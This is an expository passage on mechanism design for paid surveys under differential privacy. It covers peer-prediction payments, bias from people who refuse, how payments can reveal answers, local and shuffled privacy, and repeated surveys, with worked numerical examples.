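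Lisa Fleischer and Yu-Han Lyu assume that the analyst knows how costs are distributed among people with each answer. Suppose cost coefficients are spread evenly between $0 and $100 for people whose answer is no, and between $0 and $400 for people whose answer is yes. At ε = 0.1, the analyst offers $8 for a verified no and $32 for a verified yes. In each group, 80 percent accept, so a person's decision to accept or refuse reveals nothing about their answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that privacy and truthfulness both fail if the assumed distributions are wrong. The analyst must also be able to check answers, because otherwise everyone would claim the $32.

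In Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth's model, the analyst approaches people in the street and sees who refuses. Someone who walks away gets no payment, but her refusal may reveal something about her. Suppose accepting an offer of $10 would cost her $12 in privacy and refusing would cost her $5. She accepts, because she then loses $2 instead of $5. This helps the analyst, but it leaves some people worse off than if nobody had approached them.

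Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao assume that one answer is more sensitive than the other, as with HIV status. They also assume that people with the sensitive answer worry only about being told apart from people with the ordinary answer and an equal or lower privacy cost. An analyst can then completely protect everyone above a cost threshold by counting them all as having the ordinary answer. With n people, a budget B and privacy parameter ε, their mechanism gives people a reason to report their costs honestly if their privacy-cost coefficients are at most B/(2εn). For 10,000 people, ε = 0.01 and a budget of $20,000, that limit is $100. The error is at most the number of people above the limit, plus noise of order 1/ε.

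### How peer prediction avoids the problem, and the bias that follows

In the peer-prediction survey and the truthful regressions, the analyst never asks for people's privacy costs, so nobody can reveal or misstate one. The analyst also doesn't try to compensate people whose cost coefficients exceed the threshold τ. Someone with a coefficient of a billion dollars, for example, may decline or lie, and the analyst accepts the resulting error.

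That error can be systematic. Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 people have costs above τ, and 80 percent of these 500 people would truthfully say yes. If they all decline or say no, the analyst would measure a share of 26 percent when the true share is 30 percent. The analyst can't correct this by reweighting the answers, because the survey collects no information about costs. The error also affects comparisons between groups. For example, a university where an illness carries more stigma could appear healthier than one where people talk about it openly.

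The analyst could also publish a noisy count of refusals, with some extra loss of privacy. If all 500 people declined rather than lied, this count would show that the true share is between 26 and 31 percent, ignoring noise. The count would not detect people who lied.

The survey also assumes that people with the same answer have the same beliefs about everyone else, whatever their privacy costs. This assumption fails if, for example, the people who most fear exposure also live where they think the illness is rare.

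### What participants must believe

To set the payments, the analyst has to know what share of yes answers people expect from the others, given their own true answer. In the earlier example, people whose true answer is yes expect 50 percent and people whose true answer is no expect 30 percent. Saying yes pays better only for someone who expects more than 40 percent. Suppose a news report just before the survey lowers these expectations to 38 and 22 percent. If the analyst doesn't adjust the formula, everyone does better by saying no, even if everyone else is honest. An analyst who knew about the report could move the break-even point to 30 percent and restore the incentive to answer honestly.

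A successful survey can also weaken the incentive in the next one, because it leaves people more certain of the true share and so narrows the gap between the two expectations.

No payment rule can remove this dependence on beliefs when the analyst can't check the answers. If honesty is to be best for Ann whatever the others report, then for any given set of reports from the others, she must be paid at least as much for a yes as for a no when her true answer is yes, and at least as much for a no as for a yes when her true answer is no. The analyst sees only her report, so the two payments must be equal. Any privacy benefit from lying then makes lying better for her than honesty.

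Answering honestly is therefore best for Ann only if she expects enough other people to be honest. The survey also has equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer, and privacy costs make these more attractive. In the earlier survey of 10,000 people with linear costs, each participant earns $5.40 if everyone says no, but an average of $1.80 if everyone is honest. If observers know that everyone is saying no, the published count reveals nothing about anyone. An honest participant at the threshold may have a privacy cost of $1.20, which leaves her with an average of 60 cents. Any fine that discourages unanimous answers must outweigh both the higher payments and the privacy benefit.

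### The cost of reaching people

The vanishing budget also assumes that contacting another person costs nothing. Suppose that contacting each participant costs k dollars, that privacy costs are cε², and that the analyst wants noise with an average size of r. This requires ε = 1/(rn), so the total cost is

kn + c/(r²n).

As the number of participants grows, the first term rises and the second falls. The total is lowest at n = √(c/k)/r, where it equals 2√(ck)/r. With k = $1, c = $200 and r = 0.01, the cheapest survey has about 1,400 participants and costs about $2,800. A survey of a million people would cost just over $1 million, nearly all of it for contacting them. If privacy costs are linear, compensation is $20,000 at any size, so each extra participant adds $1 to the total.

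### Paying for honest data without privacy

Two mechanisms from 2025 reward honest data without any privacy guarantee. Both compare each contributor's data with other people's, as peer prediction does.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies contributors who hold whole datasets and might pad them with fabricated data. For each contributor, the mechanism picks a random data point from the others and finds the share of the others' remaining data at or below it. It then predicts that share from the contributor's submission and penalises the squared error. If everyone knows the probability distribution from which the data's source was drawn, the mechanism can make the best possible prediction from honest data. Altering the data cannot improve the prediction on average, so honesty is an exact equilibrium. For yes-or-no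 data, this amounts to scoring a predicted share of answers, much as the private survey does but without the noise.

A second version doesn't need such knowledge. It adds some of the other contributors' data to a contributor's submission, then compares the result directly with the others' data. Honesty is then only approximately the best strategy, but the possible gain from lying shrinks as the datasets grow. In one test, a contributor with 2,500 genuine sentences added 2,500 written by a small language model, and the average penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005.

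This version would not suit the survey, where each participant has only one answer. If 30 percent of people would truthfully say yes, someone whose true answer is yes would match the others slightly better by saying no.

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a broker who pays contributors to collect measurements and sells the data to buyers who want to estimate an average. The broker asks the contributor with the lowest collection cost to collect all but one of the measurements, and the contributor with the second lowest to collect the last one. Each contributor's payment falls with the squared difference between their two averages. Honesty is a Nash equilibrium even though nobody has prior knowledge of the true average, but it is not a dominant strategy. The paper proves that no mechanism can make honesty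 dominant while still getting anyone to collect data, because a contributor can invent her measurements for free if the others collect nothing.

The broker knows everyone's data collection costs, and these are unrelated to what the data show, so the mechanism avoids the problem of costs that reveal people's answers. But it would be a poor way to pay for personal information, because a contributor who knows the payment formula can use her own payment to narrow the other contributor's single measurement to two possible values. If that measurement were someone's blood pressure, the payment would nearly disclose it.

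## Who has to be trusted, and what if payments are seen?

The surveys and regressions described so far assume people trust the analyst, who receives every raw report and knows every payment. Joint differential privacy protects Ann from the other participants and from outsiders, but not from the analyst, an employee who copies the file, or a court that demands it. Wang and colleagues point out that some companies prefer not to hold raw data because of possible subpoenas. Ann also has to trust the analyst to add the promised noise and keep her payment confidential.

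### What a payment reveals about an answer

Anyone who sees Ann's payment and the published result can usually work out her answer. In the survey of 1,000 people with a noisy count of 307, the analyst pays $15.32 for a yes and $14.63 for a no. If Ann's brother finds a payment of $15.32 on her bank statement, he knows she said yes. A smaller ε would not help her, because he can put the published noisy count into the payment formula himself.

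The survey of 10,000 people has the same weakness. With linear privacy costs, it pays $12s − $4.20 for a yes and $5.40 − $12s for a no, where s is the estimated share of yes answers among the others. A payment of $1.80 could mean a yes when the share is 50 percent or a no when it is 30 percent, and anyone who sees the payment can tell which from the published share. The two payments match to the nearest cent only if the share is within about 0.04 percentage points of 40 percent.

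In the truthful regression of Cummings and colleagues, Ann's payment reveals her report less directly. The payment depends on a prediction p from an unpublished model and on the value q that her report implies. An observer who saw the payment and could estimate p closely could narrow q to two candidates, one on each side of p.

A mechanism can keep Ann's answer differentially private and still reward honesty, even if an observer sees her payment. As shown earlier, it can flip reports at random before calculating payments, which satisfies the standard definition, and that definition covers visible payments. Ghosh and colleagues' statement that no mechanism can be both truthful and differentially private at any finite ε when her payment is visible is therefore too strong for her answer.

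The statement is correct for mechanisms that, like theirs, never pay people who decline. Any payment to Ann then proves that she took part. No finite ε allows a payment to have zero probability if she declines and positive probability if she takes part. Huang and Kannan (2012) face a similar problem with auctions in *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*. If a bidder who places no value on any item never pays, a private auction can never charge anyone. They therefore guarantee only that bidders do not lose on average. A survey analyst could likewise pay some of the people who decline, so that a payment would not prove participation.

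### What taking part reveals about privacy costs

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that a visible payment shows that Ann's cost of taking part was lower than the payment. If she accepts $20 at ε = 0.1 and her privacy cost is cε, her cost coefficient c is at most $200. Whether this matters depends on the model. Ghosh and Roth analyse one model in which people care only about how the analyst uses their answers, and another in which they also care about how their stated costs are used.

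Even someone who cares only about keeping her answer private may be exposed if costs and answers are related. Suppose again that 3,000 of 10,000 people would truthfully say yes, and that 500 people decline, 400 of whom would have said yes. An observer who learns that Ann took part lowers his estimate that her answer is yes from 30 to 27 percent. If he learns that she declined, he raises it to 80 percent. When nearly everyone takes part, taking part reveals little, and the amount of the payment is the greater danger to participants, while those who decline are exposed because they receive no payment.

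In *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, Fleischer and Lyu (2012) use the contract described earlier so that a person's decision to take part doesn't reveal their answer. But the price still depends on the answer, so if the contract pays $8 for a no and $32 for a yes, anyone who sees the payment learns the answer. Fleischer and Lyu also require the payments to be differentially private, a requirement that fixed prices like these cannot meet.

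### Hiding or blurring the payment

In practice, a bank processes the transfer, a tax office may ask about the income, someone at home may open the letter, and an employer could demand to see the payment. Joint differential privacy does not protect the recipient from any of them once they know the amount. Huang and Kannan explicitly assume that each payment goes through a secure channel and that only the recipient and a few trusted parties, such as the organiser or the bank, can see it.

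They also study adding Laplace noise to the payments. In their auctions, no bidder's price exceeds 1 before noise. Noise of scale 1/ε is enough if each bidder sees only her own price, but their method uses noise of scale n/ε if all n prices are public, because one bid can change every price. With 10,000 bidders, ε = 0.1 and prices of at most $1, these scales are $10 and $100,000. The smaller amount of noise protects a bidder only from other bidders acting alone, which is a weaker guarantee than joint privacy.

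A survey needs far less noise than an auction with public prices. Ann's report affects other people's payments only through the noisy count, which is already private, so the analyst only has to add noise to Ann's own payment to protect her. In the survey of 10,000, when the share is 30 percent, someone who says no receives $1.80 and someone who says yes owes 60 cents. The gap is $2.40, so Laplace noise of scale $2.40/0.1 = $24 hides which amount applies, at ε = 0.1. Adding the count's own ε of 0.006 gives a total of 0.106, even if every payment is public.

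This noise averages zero, so on average honesty pays as well as before. But a typical payment would be about $24 above or below the dollar or so that participants expect, and nearly half of the participants would owe money.

### Adding noise before reporting

People who do not trust the analyst can randomise their own answers, which is called local differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, a participant sends her true answer with probability 52.5 percent and the opposite answer with probability 47.5 percent. If 30 percent of people would truthfully say yes, about 49 percent of the reports will be yes. The analyst recovers the true share by subtracting 47.5 points and dividing the remaining 1.5 points by 0.05.

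That division multiplies random error by 20. With 10,000 participants, the share of yes reports has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 points. In general, the error is about 1/(ε√n).

| 10,000 participants, ε = 0.1 | Formula | Typical error due to privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted analyst adds noise to the total | 1/(εn) | 0.1 points |
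| Each participant randomises her answer | 1/(ε√n) | 10 points |

To bring the local error down to 0.1 points, the analyst would need 100 million participants.

A better questionnaire would not close the gap. *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) proves that for small ε, the worst-case squared error of any locally private estimate of an average is at least of order 1/(nε²), even if the analyst asks follow-up questions that depend on earlier replies. If each person reports d numbers instead of one, the bound becomes d²/(nε²).

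*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) helps explain where the factor of √n comes from. Suppose someone removes the names from n randomised reports and shuffles them. An observer who sees only the shuffled reports learns much less about Ann, and her ε falls to roughly ε/√n. Shuffling does not change the total, so the local estimate must be about as inaccurate as a central one with an ε that is √n times smaller. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this argument to ordinary tables of data, such as survey responses, and finds that it does not apply to some statistics about networks.

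### Paying people to add the right amount of noise

The analyst cannot see how much noise Ann added, so Ann could report the result of a coin toss and reveal nothing about her opinion. Wang and colleagues therefore design payments that make the intended ε her best choice. They prove that in equilibrium each person either randomises as described above or sends a report unrelated to her true opinion.

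In the earlier example, each opinion about an unknown fact is right with probability 0.8, and the privacy cost is $200 times ε. Here we also assume that yes and no are equally likely. If the analyst knew the fact, she would pay $1,337 for a report that matched it and nothing otherwise. A participant who uses ε = 0.1 matches it 51.5 percent of the time, which gives the earlier average of $688. Using slightly less noise would raise the participant's expected payment and privacy cost by the same amount, so the participant has no reason to change.

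The analyst does not know the fact, so she uses the majority of the other reports. With 10,000 participants, this majority is right 99.9 percent of the time, and the average payment is about $690. With 1,000 participants, it is right only 83 percent of the time, and the analyst has to pay an average of about $1,040 to create the same incentive.

That incentive is very weak. When the analyst knows the fact, following the scheme leaves the participant with $668.37 after her privacy cost, while tossing a coin leaves her with $668.34. If her cost coefficient were $201 instead of $200, she would do better tossing the coin. If it were $199, her best ε would be 0.17. Wang and colleagues assume that the analyst knows everyone's privacy cost function, and with linear costs a tiny error in that function can make the reports worthless. Quadratic costs leave more room for error. If the cost is cε², following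 the scheme is worth about $2 more than tossing a coin, and the average payment is only $138.

With linear costs, buying a lot of information from a few people is also much cheaper than buying a little from many. Wang and colleagues choose the ε that gives the most information per dollar, then recruit just enough people to reach the target accuracy. In this example, an analyst who wants at most a 1 percent chance of getting the fact wrong should aim for an ε of about 1.7, which takes 49 people and about $88,000. At ε = 0.1, the same method needs about 10,000 people and $7 million. Distrust of the analyst can therefore lead to a survey that gives a small group weak privacy.

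### Trusting some people but not others

Other designs require less trust than relying on a single analyst and less noise than local privacy. Steinke's *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) divides the work among several organisations and assumes only that they do not collude. In *Differential Privacy on Trust Graphs* (2024), each person trusts a known set of others, such as friends or colleagues, with her data. A stronger version still protects her if up to a fixed number of them prove untrustworthy.

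Paying for honest answers complicates all of these designs. Shuffling separates reports from names, but the analyst needs to know whom to pay. Dividing the data among organisations can hide Ann's report from each of them, but whoever sends her an exact payment can work out her answer from the amount. A paid survey that hides answers from the payer therefore has to make the payments less precise, or base them on answers that people have already randomised.

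### Letting people choose their own privacy

People may also want different levels of privacy. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (2022) studies an analyst who jointly chooses the estimate, the payments and each person's privacy loss, ε. If the analyst is trusted, a nearly optimal estimate is a weighted average of people's answers, with Laplace noise added once. Someone whose answer gets half as much weight as another person's has half the ε. With an untrusted analyst, each person adds noise to their own answer before the analyst takes a weighted average.

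If nobody sets the noise levels, people may add too much. Elzayn and Schutzman (2019), in *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, model people who want their public guesses to be close to both the truth and the average guess, but do not want others to infer their private information. A firm that polls its employees about a new product could face this problem. The loss of accuracy is largest when people care strongly about privacy and smallest when their information was already poor. Their model measures how accurately others can guess a person's information, and the noise people add does not satisfy differential privacy.

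*Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies the same tension under differential privacy. Participants, such as hospitals, pool noisy data to estimate an average. They are not paid, but those who join can use the result. With k members, a member's privacy cost is c · k^h · ε, where the exponent h depends on who can observe what.

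The next table shows how fast the variance of the estimate can fall as the number of potential members, n, grows. In the last column, a coordinator sets one ε for everyone, but people still decide whether to join.

| What observers can see | h | Each member chooses her own ε | Coordinator sets one ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the combined result | −1 | n^(−1/3) | 1/n |
| Each member's noisy data, with a cost that does not depend on group size | 0 | No steady improvement | n^(−1/3) |
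| Each member's noisy data, with every new member adding equally to the risk | 1 | No steady improvement | No steady improvement |

When members choose for themselves, each one ignores the benefit of her accuracy to the others. Bassily and colleagues give an example with three members, where c = 1, h = 0 and each member's data has a variance of 1. Each member chooses ε = 0.76, and the shared estimate has a variance of 1.48, which is worse than using her own data alone. A coordinator would set ε at 1.10 and reduce the variance to 0.89. In large groups, a coordinator who sets a single ε does as well as one who controls everything, up to a constant factor.

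This suggests that an analyst who can't be trusted with raw data may still be useful for setting the noise level. But the model assumes that everyone knows everyone's privacy costs and that people add noise to their true data, so it doesn't address lying.

### Asking the same people again

By composition, twelve monthly surveys, each at ε = 0.1, have a total ε of 1.2, so an observer who starts out 50 percent sure of Ann's answer could end up 77 percent sure. Compensation can rise even faster than the total ε. If Ann's privacy cost is at most $200 times the square of her total ε, one survey costs her up to $2 and all twelve up to $288.

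A trusted analyst can limit the privacy loss by checking privately whether the last published figure is still accurate and recalculating it only when it is not. The problem is harder with an untrusted analyst, because if Ann randomises her answer afresh each day, the analyst can eventually average out the noise.

She can avoid this by randomising once and storing the result. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) describes a method in which a person's device prepares one noisy response for each possible true value and reuses it. This works well while her true answer stays the same. But at ε = 0.1, the stored responses for yes and no differ about half the time. When they differ, her report changes if her true answer does, and the analyst can be certain of the change. The method therefore violates differential privacy at every ε, although the leak is limited. *Frequency Estimation of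 Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the privacy loss grows with the number of changes.

*Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021) examines methods that add fresh noise to the stored response for each report. A single report reveals less than the stored response would, and if the person's answer doesn't change, the total privacy loss never exceeds the ε of the stored response.

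*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (2018) gives a different method, which detects changes in the population with modest privacy loss if the changes are infrequent. The privacy guarantee always holds, but the method is accurate only if each person collects enough data in every reporting period. It therefore suits a phone that records its owner's habits better than a survey about whether someone has an illness.
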